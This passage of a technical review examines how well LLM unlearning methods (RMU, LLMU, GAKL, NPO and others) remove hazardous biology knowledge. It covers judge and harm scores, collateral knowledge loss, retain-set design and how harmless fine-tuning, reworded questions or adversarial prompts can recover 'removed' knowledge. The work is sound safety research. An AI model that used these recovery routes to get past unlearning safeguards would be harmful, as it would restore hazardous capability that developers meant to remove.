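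The retention score of 4.19 is almost the same as the original model's average of 4.21, but only because a rise in readability from 5.53 to 7.13 offset drops in specificity, from 3.45 to 2.56, and logic, from 3.64 to 2.88. The answers became easier to read but less informative, which makes them less useful to someone asking a technical question.

The width of the scope also matters. When Liao and colleagues widened it on TOFU from the profiles of particular authors to personal information in general, the model began to refuse questions that only hinted at something personal. It would be easy to make the same mistake in biosecurity by setting the scope to "dangerous biology", which covers much of medicine.

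The explanations could add hazardous content to the training set. The generating model reads every hazardous item, and Liao and colleagues intend its reasoning to capture the knowledge behind the item, so the explanations could end up describing what makes each one dangerous. Harmless questions mark the boundary with examples of what is allowed, without describing the hazard. They can show a model that a question about lupus is not forbidden, though not that a Spanish translation of a forbidden question is.

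## Testing an unlearned model with the questions

To test an unlearned model, a developer asks it and the original model each question that passed filtering, has another language model rate the answers, and compares the average ratings. Ko and colleagues did this for all four methods and found large losses that mostly did not show up on general exams.

### The judge score and the harm score

For the judge score, GPT-4o mini reads a question and an answer, writes a short assessment, and rates the answer from 1 to 10. It has no reference answer, so it relies on its own knowledge. The rating combines several qualities, including relevance, accuracy and depth, so a 5 could mean a correct but thin answer or a detailed one with mistakes. A 1 is easier to interpret, because answers that get it are typically incomplete or gibberish.

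For the harm score, GPT-4o reads a harmful request from the forget set and the model's reply. It gives a 1 if the reply would substantially help the person who asked and a 0 if it wouldn't, ignoring any disclaimers. The harm score is the share of replies that get a 1.

The judge score and the harm score have to be read together, because a model that has unlearned nothing keeps a high judge score, and a model that answers everything with gibberish has a harm score of zero. You et al. saw both failures in models that handle images, using a similar 1-to-10 rating. KL minimization, essentially the same method as GAKL, barely changed the quality of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers to harmless questions (7.19 before, 7.13 after), but the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 17% to 25%. Negative preference optimization stopped every harmful request to LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the quality of its answers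 to harmless questions fell to 1.00, the lowest possible rating.

Ko and colleagues trained LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD until the harm score reached zero. The forget set has 50 requests, so the score moves in steps of 0.02, and zero means that the model helped with none of them. The model had trained on those same requests, so a zero is weak evidence that it would not help with new ones. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) criticise other work on PKU-SafeRLHF in *Position* for claiming success on the requests used in training, even though the dataset has a separate test set.

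### How the answers changed

The table shows the judge scores on the questions about extracted terms and the scores on two general tests. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates written answers from 1 to 10. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam, scored as percent correct.

| Method | Questions | Judge score | Answers scored 1 after unlearning | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 161 | 7.26 → 3.45 | 38.5% | 6.70 → 5.08 | 53.5 → 51.2 |
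| GAKL | 161 | 7.26 → 2.26 | 75.2% | 6.70 → 5.49 | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| NPOGD | 161 | 7.26 → 3.66 | 31.7% | 6.70 → 6.04 | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| RMU | 105 | 7.85 → 4.50 | 45.7% | 7.26 → 6.96 | 58.5 → 57.4 |

Before unlearning, none of the answers to these questions scored 1. Afterwards, GAKL's model failed completely on three questions out of four.

The results for RMU are the best evidence that the damage is concentrated near the forget set. Its judge score fell by 43%, while its score on MT-Bench, which also requires written answers, fell by only 4%. The evidence from LLMU is less clear because its MT-Bench score fell by 24%, enough for a developer who ran only that test to know something was wrong. Part of the contrast with MMLU probably comes from MMLU's multiple-choice format, since a model that can no longer write a sensible paragraph may still choose the right answer.

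RMU's average also hides a sharp split. If 45.7% of the answers scored 1, the others must have averaged

$$\frac{4.495-0.457\times 1}{1-0.457}\approx 7.4$$

This is close to the original model's 7.85. RMU seems to have ruined some answers and left the rest nearly intact. The same calculation gives about 5 for LLMU and NPOGD, so those methods also weakened many of the answers they didn't ruin.

The methods failed in different ways. Ko and colleagues also had a model rate the answers from 1 to 5 on relevance, accuracy, completeness, fluency and consistency. Fluency was GAKL's lowest rating, at 1.62, but LLMU's highest, at 3.08. LLMU scored 2.64 for relevance and 2.45 for accuracy. It trains a model to give unrelated responses to harmful prompts, and the model apparently learned to do the same for harmless ones. Asked for the best way to lose weight, it replied, "Ah, the smell of freedom is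 so sweet, like sugarcane in Cuba".

RMU's failures were sometimes less readable. One question, at the level of a first-year student, asked how virology relates to other sciences, such as molecular biology and medicine. The original model's answer scored at least 7. The unlearned model's answer began "In- Nomen, the ac (A) to" and never became coherent. This example came from the wider search described below, not from the 105 questions about extracted terms.

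### When the damage happened

Ko and colleagues also tested LLMU at earlier points in its training:

| Training step | Harm score | Judge score on adjacent questions | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.54 | 7.16 | 6.50 |
| 600 | 0.04 | 7.01 | 6.32 |
| 740 | 0.00 | 3.45 | 5.08 |

At step 600, only two of the 50 replies still helped with a harmful request, and the model answered the adjacent questions almost as well as before. The judge score then halved as training removed the last two harmful replies. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on the decision to train until the harm score was exactly zero.

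Step 600 was not necessarily the right place to stop. Two harmful replies in 50 could be unacceptable, depending on what they contain, and the wider search found many questions that the model failed at that step, with an average judge score of 1.27. But a developer who looked only at the final model would miss how sudden the loss was. Comparing two methods by their final harm scores can also mislead, because one may have trained well past the point where most of the forgetting happened.

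### Searching for failures

Questions about extracted terms can reveal damage only near those terms. To find damage further away, Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. Llama-2-7B wrote the questions, and GPT-4o mini judged each one along with the unlearned model's answer. The highest reward for answer quality, 10, went to a valid question that the unlearned model answered with gibberish.

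Ko and colleagues saved the questions that earned a 10, filtered them and removed near-duplicates. This left 75 questions for RMU, 300 for NPOGD and 350 each for LLMU and GAKL. When they put these questions to the unlearned models, between 82.3% and 98.7% of each model's answers scored 1. RMU had the highest share, with 74 answers out of 75.

The 98.7% failure rate mainly measures how consistently the model repeats its failures, because the set contains only questions it had already failed. We can learn almost nothing from it about how often an ordinary user would get gibberish. Suppose a model fails one harmless question in a hundred. A search that tries 10,000 questions could collect about 100 failures, and the model would probably fail nearly all of them again. Its failure rate on the collected questions would be close to 100%, while its rate in ordinary use would still be 1%.

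The search also did not reward finding questions that the original model answered well, although a good original answer is the second condition for a knowledge hole. For LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, the original model averaged only about 6 on the questions the search found, compared with 7.26 on those about extracted terms. Some of the questions it found were odd ones to ask a language model, such as what makes it feel most alive. For RMU, the original model averaged 7.75, so the questions themselves are less likely to explain the low scores after unlearning.

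The search is more useful for showing where failures can occur. For LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, the questions covered everyday subjects such as food, history and folklore. NPOGD's model, for example, began a sensible answer about how fat affects the flavour of food and then repeated the number 1. RMU's questions were mostly about viruses, vaccines and related research. This fits the small change in RMU's MT-Bench score and suggests that RMU did less damage on subjects far from its forget set. But the search started from different questions for RMU, so the unlearning method may not be the only reason for the difference.

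### How far to trust the scores

A different judge would probably not have changed the main result. Ko and colleagues repeated the LLMU experiment and had GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini rate the answers. The average scores after unlearning were 5.24, 5.45 and 5.78 respectively, each a drop of a little over two points. OpenAI made all three judges, so they may miss some of the same errors, but gibberish is easy for any judge to recognise. Their agreement would be harder to trust if they were judging factual errors in fluent answers.

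The size of the drop is much less certain. The main experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. In the repeat, Ko and colleagues trained all the weights at a lower learning rate. They used three random seeds, which determine a run's random choices, and collected three sets of answers from each resulting model. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the average score fell from 7.33 to 5.24, whereas with LoRA it had fallen from 7.26 to 3.45. The share of answers scoring 1 was 24%, compared with 38.5% with LoRA.

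The standard deviation after unlearning was 2.05, about as large as the drop. For the original model it was only 0.12, so most of the variation probably came from the unlearning runs rather than from the sampling of answers or the judge. One run may have done far more damage than another with the same settings. Ko and colleagues don't give harm scores for these three models, so the smaller average drop could also mean that the unlearning was less effective.

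They report that the drop is statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.016. Those values match a t-test that treats all nine sets of answers as independent. But the nine sets came from three models, and asking the same model again reveals little about how another unlearning run would turn out. If the three models are the sample and the standard deviation stays the same, the p-value is roughly 0.2. The repeat therefore shows that LLMU can do serious damage when it trains all the weights, but three runs are too few to estimate how much damage it usually does.

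The question sets are also small. With 105 questions, RMU's 45.7% has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way if the questions are independent. The true margin is probably wider, because several questions can come from the same paper. Effects as large as GAKL's or RMU's would still be clear, but a difference of a few points between methods might be noise. LLMU and NPOGD, for example, are only 0.2 points apart.

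The results also don't show whether RMU is better or worse than the other methods. Ko and colleagues tested RMU on Zephyr-7B with biology papers, and the others on Mistral-7B-Instruct with harmful chatbot answers. The retain sets, the adjacent questions and the rule for when to stop training also differed. Any of these differences could explain RMU's higher score after unlearning. Ko and colleagues matched methods with models and data to follow earlier work, which makes each result easier to compare with the paper that introduced the method but harder to compare with the other results.

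Both models date from 2023 and have about seven billion parameters. Larger, newer models may represent neighbouring concepts more distinctly and lose less, but these experiments didn't include any. You and colleagues also found damage after RMU in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to text models. But LLaVA-1.5-7B is also a 7B model from 2023, and their questions weren't about extracted terms.

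### An ordinary question in a hazardous context

Thaker and colleagues kept the wording of MMLU questions but replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is common in WMDP's forget corpus. They excluded questions worded with "except" or "not", where the new option might have been right. The original Zephyr-7B generally did better on the changed questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. After RMU, the model's accuracy fell by 28%.

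*SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025) puts two questions in one prompt, one about an invented TOFU author that the model should forget and one about an author it should remember. With methods that don't train a fixed refusal, the score on the author to be remembered fell to about the level of the score on the author to be forgotten. The paper's separability score is the average score on the authors to be remembered minus the average on those to be forgotten, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the averages are equal. One method scored 0.97 for forgetting and 0.72 for retention when the questions were asked separately, but its separability score was only 0.04 when they were asked together.

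Ling and colleagues adapted both designs to test RA², their own unlearning method. The harder test puts a WMDP question and its answer before an MMLU question and scores only the MMLU answer. One of their prompts begins with a question about telling natural epidemics from deliberate attacks and ends with a problem in abstract algebra. On this test, RMU's MMLU accuracy fell from 56.4% to 29.4%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. The original model fell only from 58.1% to 55.9%, so distraction explains little of RMU's loss.

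RA²'s accuracy fell from 56.6% to 43.0%. RMU pushes activations from forget-set texts in a random direction, whereas RA² pulls each one towards the most similar retain-set activations, on the theory that later layers can still process those. When Ling and colleagues reversed the pull, MMLU accuracy stayed at 57.1%, but accuracy after a WMDP question fell to 24.0%. This is good evidence that the direction of the change matters as well as its strength.

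RA²'s score still drops a lot, and its advantage depends on the model. On Qwen3-8B, its score fell 16 points, from 66.6% to 50.6%, while RMU's fell about 13, from 57.3% to 44.5%. RA² finished higher mainly because it had initially done less harm to general knowledge.

The amount of context also matters. Ling and colleagues put only the label "biosecurity risk" before questions, including ones on subjects as distant as accounting. The RMU model answered 50.2% correctly, compared with 53.1% for the original model, a much smaller drop than a complete WMDP question caused.

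### Losing knowledge or losing access to it

In these tests, a model can fail a question that it answers correctly in another setting. A biosecurity preface made RMU's model fail the chlorophyll question. The preface can't have removed the fact from the model, so something about the context stopped the model from using it.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Unlearning trains the model to produce disrupted activations whenever it reads forget-set text, so the words in that text become triggers. They model a trigger word in a harmless question as random noise added to the activations, with variance η in every direction. To a first approximation, the resulting change Δ in the output follows

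$$\Delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\;\eta J^{\top}J)$$

where J measures how sensitive the output is to the activations. More noise or greater sensitivity makes a wrong answer more likely. The noise is an assumption, based on how the activations moved in their experiments, but it led to a prediction they could check. A stronger push in RMU should make the model more fragile, and accuracy on questions containing "SARS-CoV-2" did tend to fall as they increased the push.

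They also found the problem in methods other than RMU. The inserted term cut accuracy by 19.0% for RMU and by 50.9% for negative preference optimization with a KL penalty. They conclude that current methods hide knowledge instead of erasing it.

The context tests therefore measure whether a model can still use its knowledge when hazardous vocabulary is nearby. Ko and colleagues test knowledge of the vocabulary itself. A model could pass one kind of test and fail the other. For example, it might solve an algebra problem after a WMDP question but be unable to define cytomegalovirus, or the reverse.

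The two can also overlap, which makes a low judge score harder to interpret. A question about an extracted term usually contains the term, and if the term acts as a trigger, the model may produce gibberish even though it still has the knowledge. A tester could check for this by asking for the same fact in other words, such as by describing the symptoms of lupus and asking which disease causes them. If the model names lupus but can't answer "What is lupus?", it still has the knowledge and is failing because of the wording. Ko and colleagues didn't make this comparison, so their scores show that the models stopped giving good answers, but not how much the models had forgotten.

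## Adding the questions to the retain set

Ko and colleagues tried two ways of training a model on the harmless questions that unlearning with LLMU made it fail, and neither worked well. One trained the model on the questions after unlearning, and the other did so during unlearning. Their aim was to explore possible strategies, not to solve the problem.

### Repairing the model afterwards

In the first experiment, Ko and colleagues took the model that LLMU had produced and trained it further on the adjacent questions and the questions from the wider search together. One version used ordinary training (gradient descent) and the other used a KL loss. The last three columns give judge scores:

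| Model | Harm score | Adjacent questions | Searched questions used in the repair | Questions from a new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 7.26 | 5.88 | – |
| After LLMU | 0.00 | 3.45 | 1.13 | – |
| Repaired, ordinary training | 0.10 | 7.49 | 5.00 | 1.46 |
| Repaired, KL loss | 0.90 | 7.23 | 5.85 | 2.25 |

Both versions brought the adjacent answers back to about the original model's level, but the harmful behaviour also returned. The model helped with 5 of the 50 harmful requests after ordinary training and with 45 after training with the KL loss. The length of training made little difference. At three points in the training, the harm score was between 0.08 and 0.12 for ordinary training and between 0.80 and 0.90 for the KL loss.

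The KL version probably restored so much because it trains the model to imitate another one. If that was the original model, as in LLMU's KL penalty, the repair trained the unlearned model to match one that still answered harmful requests. The scores fit this explanation, since the KL version finished within 0.04 of the original model on both sets of questions. LoRA may have made the reversal easier. All the unlearning was in a small set of added weights, so if the repair trained those same weights, the simplest way to match the original model was to cancel their effect.

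When Ko and colleagues ran the wider search again on the repaired models, 65.5% of the answers to the new questions scored 1 after ordinary training, but only 15% did after the KL version. They think the new failures suggest that repairing some knowledge holes leaves the model open to others. A search that keeps only failures can't show how common failures are. The KL version may have fewer bad failures because so little of the unlearning was left.

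Unlearning until the harm score reached zero and then repairing the damage had little advantage over stopping earlier, even with the better repair. At step 600 of the original LLMU run, the harm score was 0.04 and the adjacent score was 7.01. The model repaired with ordinary training was more harmful and scored only about half a point higher on the adjacent questions, although it had just been trained on them.

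The experiment doesn't show what the adjacent questions contributed. If Ko and colleagues used all 350 searched questions that they had kept for LLMU, the 161 adjacent ones made up less than half of the training data. They also didn't try repairing a model with unrelated harmless questions, which might have brought back just as much harmful behaviour. A retain set is used alongside a forget term, but this experiment tested further training after unlearning. The forget term was no longer active, so nothing in the training opposed the return of the hazardous knowledge.

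### Repeating the unlearning with a mixed retain set

In the second experiment, Ko and colleagues did change the retain set, replacing the 817 TruthfulQA questions with a mixture of the same size: 100 adjacent questions, 600 questions from the search and 117 from TruthfulQA. They ran LLMU again from the start, searched the new model for failures, put some of them into the next retain set, and repeated this for three rounds. The 100 adjacent questions stayed the same throughout.

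| Run | Harm score | Adjacent questions | Adjacent answers scored 1 | Questions from that run's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 0.00 | 3.45 | 38.5% | 1.13 |
| Round 1 | 0.00 | 6.15 | 8.1% | 1.14 |
| Round 2 | 0.00 | 2.45 | 65.2% | 1.06 |
| Round 3 | 0.00 | 4.66 | 27.6% | 1.09 |

The harm score is zero in every row because Ko and colleagues chose the point in each run where it reached zero. These zeros show that LLMU could still remove the harmful answers with this retain set, at least for the 50 requests it trained on, but not whether the mixture made forgetting easier or harder.

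Round 1 looks promising on its own, but in round 2 the model did worse than it had with no adjacent questions in the retain set. The three rounds average 4.42, with a standard deviation of 1.86. The single run without adjacent questions scored 3.45, well within one standard deviation of that average. The searched questions changed between rounds, so the rounds are not repeats of one experiment, but LLMU's results had varied about as much between random seeds when Ko and colleagues trained all the weights. The choice of stopping point could also have a large effect, as it had in the original run.

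A separate result gives the scores for the retain-set questions themselves. After one round of mitigation, which is presumably round 1, the 100 adjacent questions in the retain set had risen from 3.41 to 6.09. Combining this with the average for all 161 gives a score for the 61 questions that the model had not trained on:

$$\frac{161\times 6.149-100\times 6.091}{61}\approx 6.2$$

The same calculation gives about 3.5 for those questions before the change, so they improved as much as the questions in the retain set. Training on some adjacent questions may protect others, but this result would only show protection between closely related questions, because both groups come from the same 50 harmful answers, with up to four questions from each. Alternatively, this particular run may have done less damage overall.

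Round 2 makes the second explanation more likely. The lowest possible judge score is 1. Even if all 61 questions outside the retain set had scored 1, the 100 inside it could have averaged no more than

$$\frac{161\times 2.447-61\times 1}{100}\approx 3.3$$

This is slightly below the 3.41 the same questions had scored when they weren't in the retain set. In that round, including the questions did not visibly protect them.

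The searched questions gained little as well. With 600 of them in the retain set, the average score of their answers rose from 1.11 to 2.25, and 62% of the answers still scored below 2. The model may not have trained on them often enough. Ko and colleagues ran LLMU for at most 1,000 steps with a batch size of 2, so if each step used two retain questions, the model trained on each of the 817 no more than two or three times. More passes, or a larger weight on the retain term, might have preserved the model's answers better.

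The second experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the adjacent questions either. It added 100 of them to the retain set along with 600 searched questions, while removing 700 TruthfulQA questions. A clearer test would add only adjacent questions, repeat each run with several seeds, and measure the result on questions from other source texts.

Ko and colleagues conclude that unlearning faces a persistent trade-off, because restoring lost knowledge brings back harmful content or creates new knowledge holes. They recommend predicting which harmless knowledge is at risk and protecting it in advance. Adjacent questions suit this well because a developer can write them from the forget set before unlearning begins, but neither experiment used them alone for this purpose.

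### Scores on questions used in training

The adjacent score of 7.49 after ordinary training is the highest in either experiment, but it was measured only on questions the model had just trained on. The model could have learned the answers to those 161 questions without recovering related knowledge.

Peleg and colleagues measured how misleading such scores can be. They removed facts about the Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using a retain set of 125 questions on other spaceflight subjects. They then tested the model on reworded versions of the retain questions and on new questions about the same subjects. With negative preference optimization, accuracy on the reworded questions rose from 27.7% to 76.5%, while accuracy on the new questions fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. With gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, accuracy rose to 44.9% on the reworded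 questions and fell to 13.6% on the new ones.

A developer who tested only the retain questions would have concluded that unlearning had improved the model's knowledge of spaceflight. The methods that trained the model to match the original model's outputs on the retain set, instead of fixed answers, did not inflate scores in this way. Their scores on the reworded questions stayed close to the original 27.7%, and their scores on the different questions changed by at most four points.

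This seems to conflict with Ko and colleagues' repair, in which imitating the original model brought back far more harm than ordinary training did. But in the spaceflight experiment, a forget term opposed the imitation throughout, whereas nothing opposed it in the repair. The KL loss may therefore work well in a retain set but poorly in a later repair.

### Why close data might reteach the hazard

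Li and colleagues chose Wikitext over their general biology papers because RMU worked better with it. They suspected that training on the biology papers, which were so similar to the forget set, would restore the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

A simple calculation shows why this is a reasonable worry. Let g_f be the gradient of the model's loss on a forget text, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that loss fastest. Let g_q be the same for a harmless question and its answer. A small step of gradient ascent on the forget text, of size η, changes the loss on the question by about

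$$\eta\, g_q\cdot g_f$$

An equally small step of ordinary training on the question changes the loss on the forget text by about

$$-\eta\, g_f\cdot g_q$$

The two changes are equal and opposite. To this approximation, training a model on the questions where forgetting hurts its performance most undoes the most forgetting.

How much protecting a question conflicts with forgetting depends on how close the question is to the forget text. Suppose a developer removes the part of the forgetting step that affects the question and keeps the rest. If c is the cosine of the angle between the question's gradient and the forget text's gradient, the remaining step raises the loss on the forget text by 1 − c² of the original amount. That is 75% when c is 0.5, but only 19% when c is 0.9. Protecting a moderately close question could therefore preserve most of the unlearning, while protecting one nearly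 identical to the forget text would cancel most of it. These figures are only illustrative, because real training takes many steps and the gradients change along the way.

The conflict is more direct in RMU. If both sets contain many sentences about how viruses infect cells, the forget term changes the same activations that the retain term penalizes changing. Using Wikitext as the retain set avoids most of this conflict but damages the model's knowledge of ordinary virology.

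### Evidence that close data helps

Several later experiments support using a retain set close to what the model should forget. Hwan Chang and Hwanhee Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, studied removing facts about particular entities. The model's performance dropped most on harmless questions with the same sentence structure as the forget set. When Chang and Lee used such questions as the retain set, the model kept its performance on them and did about as well or better on the other kinds of harmless question.

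Peleg and colleagues ran six methods on the Challenger topic, first with the 125 spaceflight questions and then with SUITE's retain set, whose questions vary much more in how closely and in what ways they relate to the topic. The table gives the results with the spaceflight questions, followed by those with SUITE. A fact counts as recoverable if the model revealed it in answer to any test question about it.

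| Method | Forget facts still recoverable (%) | Harmless questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff (gradient ascent with ordinary training) | 16 → 4 | 23.8 → 45.2 |
| Negative preference optimization | 96 → 12 | 40.8 → 39.8 |
| PDU (forgetting as a constrained problem) | 92 → 36 | 39.5 → 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 → 100 | 46.9 → 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 → 0 | 45.7 → 49.1 |
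| JensUn++, their own method | 4 → 0 | 47.1 → 50.5 |

Five of the six methods preserved more harmless knowledge with SUITE, and five forgot more thoroughly. If close questions mainly retaught the removed facts, we would expect less forgetting. RMU failed to forget with either retain set. It suppressed most facts when questioned directly, but questions worded differently recovered all of them. Li and colleagues warned about RMU in particular, and this result neither confirms nor contradicts their warning, because RMU failed even with the narrower set.

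The retain questions achieved less than the table suggests. SUITE also changes the forget set by adding reversed questions, which give a fact and ask what event it belongs to. That alone could explain why negative preference optimization and PDU improved so much at forgetting, because reversed questions had exposed their poor forgetting in the first place. Peleg and colleagues also tuned each method separately for each dataset. For GradDiff, which has the largest gain in the table, they used a learning rate ten times smaller with SUITE, and gentler training usually does less damage whatever the retain set contains.

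They also ran a cleaner comparison in which they trained JensUn++ with the same forget questions each time but removed one kind of retain question. Overall retention fell from 50.5% to 48.5% without the questions that shared the forget set's form, to 49.5% without those that shared only a word with it, and to 50.0% without general knowledge questions. Without the questions that shared only a word, accuracy on new questions of that kind rose from 62% to 68%, a difference of about three questions. These effects are small enough to be noise, but they don't support the idea that questions sharing only a word with the forget set are especially valuable.

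That matters for Ko and colleagues' procedure, which starts from shared words. Peleg and colleagues suggest that the word-sharing questions were redundant because other retain questions, such as those about the shuttle's earlier flights, already contained "Challenger". The narrow retain set had no such questions, and the model trained on it with RMU produced gibberish for all ten harmless test questions containing "Challenger", but gave plausible-looking answers when the word began with a lowercase letter. A term may therefore need to appear in a harmless retain question, but the kind of question may matter less. If so, one general question for each extracted term would be enough.

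Presenting close questions together may also help a model tell them apart. SUITE pairs each retain question with a forget question of the same type, so the model sees both at about the same time. When Peleg and colleagues removed the pairing, the share of facts recoverable after GradDiff rose from 4% to 40%, and after PDU from 36% to 72%. Retention changed by at most about three points for any method, sometimes up and sometimes down. So the pairing mainly improved forgetting, which Li and colleagues' explanation would not have predicted.

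### Giving the closest examples more weight

A developer can also use the retain set they already have and train more often on the examples closest to the forget set. Xu and colleagues do this with adaptive neighbourhood sampling, part of a reinforcement-learning method for removing facts about famous people. Before training, they compute how far the model's internal representation of each retain example is from those of the forget set. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which makes a difference count for more in directions where the forget examples vary little. They then rank the examples from closest to furthest and give each one the weight

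$$w(x)=1+\beta\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\mathrm{rank}(x)}{\lceil\alpha\,|D_r|\rceil}\right)$$

Here |D_r| is the number of retain examples, α is the share of them that counts as the neighbourhood, and β sets how much extra weight the closest ones get. The chance of drawing an example is proportional to its weight. If β is 1, the closest example comes up about twice as often as one outside the neighbourhood.

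On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding the sampling raised the retention score from 61.6 to 67.7 with one reinforcement-learning algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another. The original model scored 87.6. Forgetting hardly changed on average. The share of removed knowledge still present in answers went from 24.0 to 23.7 with the first algorithm and from 22.1 to 22.6 with the second. These results are better evidence about closeness than the main SUITE comparison, because Xu and colleagues added the sampling to an otherwise complete method.

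Xu and colleagues measured forgetting with three kinds of prompt, and the average obscures a worse result on one of them, adversarial prompts designed to get around the unlearning. On those, the recovery score rose from 26.8 to 32.5 with the first algorithm and from 31.5 to 34.0 with the second, while the score on ordinary questions fell. The sampling may have left some of the removed knowledge easier to reach, which is roughly what Li and colleagues feared. That tradeoff may be worth making for facts about celebrities, but resistance to adversarial prompts is much of the reason for unlearning hazardous knowledge.

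Xu and colleagues based the sampling on their finding that retain examples closer to the forget set were damaged more during unlearning. They also cite *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, in which Polina Dolgova and Sebastian Stich develop a theory linking the damage a retained example suffers to its similarity to the subspace of the forget examples. The dot product in the earlier calculation expresses a simple version of this relation. The theory supports using closeness to identify vulnerable examples, but it doesn't establish how much training on them reduces forgetting.

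### A clear case from image models

Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, provide the clearest example of a retain set protecting the neighbours of a removed concept. They work with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which makes images from text. Using an unlearning method called SPARE, they trained it to draw the moon when asked for a football field. They did this with three retain sets and measured the change in CLIP score, which rates how well an image matches its prompt:

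| Retain set | Football field (to be forgotten) | Indoor basketball court | Average of three other sports scenes | Average of five unrelated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other scenes | −9.9 | −12.4 | −8.8 | +0.2 |
| Sports scenes only | −15.2 | −0.08 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| No sports scenes | −14.6 | −15.5 | −15.4 | −0.3 |

When the retain set had no sports scenes, the model forgot the indoor basketball court as completely as the football field. It retained the basketball court almost perfectly when the retain set had only sports scenes, and it still forgot the football field. In this case, retain data close to the forgotten scene did not visibly reteach it.

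The standard retain set, which covered all the other scenes, protected the sports scenes only partly, probably because each one made up too small a share of the training. The same problem could affect mixtures such as Ko and colleagues', in which the adjacent questions were 100 of 817. With the sports-only set, performance on unrelated scenes, such as an abbey and a pharmacy, got slightly worse on average.

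The experiment tested one concept and one method. Benitez Pereira and colleagues chose football fields because removing them had caused a lot of damage, and SPARE because its damage followed a clear pattern, so a typical case would probably show a smaller effect. The sports scenes in the test were also in the sports-only retain set, so the result doesn't show protection for scenes the model had not trained on. By mistake, the images from before and after unlearning started from different random seeds. This adds noise, perhaps about as much as the pharmacy's unexplained gain of 3.3 points with the standard set, but not enough to account for a difference of 15 points.

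Across all the concepts and methods they tried, however, no measure of similarity reliably predicted which neighbours would be damaged. When they removed scenes with SPARE, the most similar scene was among the five most damaged in 56 of 100 cases, compared with about 5 expected by chance. For a second method, MUNBa, the figure was only just above chance. A retain set built from the most similar material can therefore miss some of the damage, and how much it misses depends on the unlearning method.

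### How much closeness is enough

Retain data that is very close to the forget set may help little more than ordinary related data. In *RepSelect*, the exchanges about animal abuse that Sondej and colleagues closely rewrote did about as well as the safe exchanges already in BeaverTails. Those existing exchanges may have been close enough, since they came from the same collection as the forget set and had the same format.

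This does not show that Wikitext would have done as well. It is also consistent with the football field result, which compared having sports scenes with having none. The two results suggest that the gain comes mainly from including some related material, and that matching the forget set more closely adds much less. General questions about extracted terms are related to the forget set without copying its sentences, so they might provide most of the benefit.

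Another reason researchers appear to disagree over closeness is that they were trying to remove different kinds of knowledge. SUITE, adaptive neighbourhood sampling and the football-field test all have a target with a reasonably clear boundary. For example, a question about the shuttle's first flight is plainly outside the facts of its last flight. Li and colleagues were removing expert-level virology, and a general biology paper can contain part of what the model should lose. A definition of a virus is safer than a whole paper, but nobody has compared the two as retain data for hazardous biology.

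### Harmless training can restore removed knowledge

Further training on harmless but related text can restore knowledge that unlearning appeared to remove, even when the text doesn't contain that knowledge. The return of harmful behaviour in Ko and colleagues' repair is one example. Peleg and colleagues found the same problem when they trained unlearned models on SUITE's own retain questions without a forget term. More of the removed facts became recoverable in 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, though the size of the effect varied widely. For Ministral-3-3B, the share of recoverable facts rose from 0% to 23% after JensUn++ and from 20% to 45% after JensUn.

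*Rethinking Benign Relearning*, from February 2026, traces the effect mainly to shared sentence structure, so it proposes paraphrasing the forget set before unlearning as a defence. This explanation fits Ko and colleagues' case fairly well, because their forget set and repair data were both questions and answers. It also suggests that general questions written to one template are a poor choice for training after unlearning, even if each one is harmless.

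It is therefore better to add the questions to the retain set from the start, while the forget term is active, than to save them for a later repair. But the forget term protects the model only during the unlearning run. People who adapt a released model routinely train it on harmless questions and answers, some of which may resemble the retain set. A developer needs to measure the harm score again after ordinary fine-tuning, because a score of zero at the end of unlearning doesn't show how long the forgetting will last.
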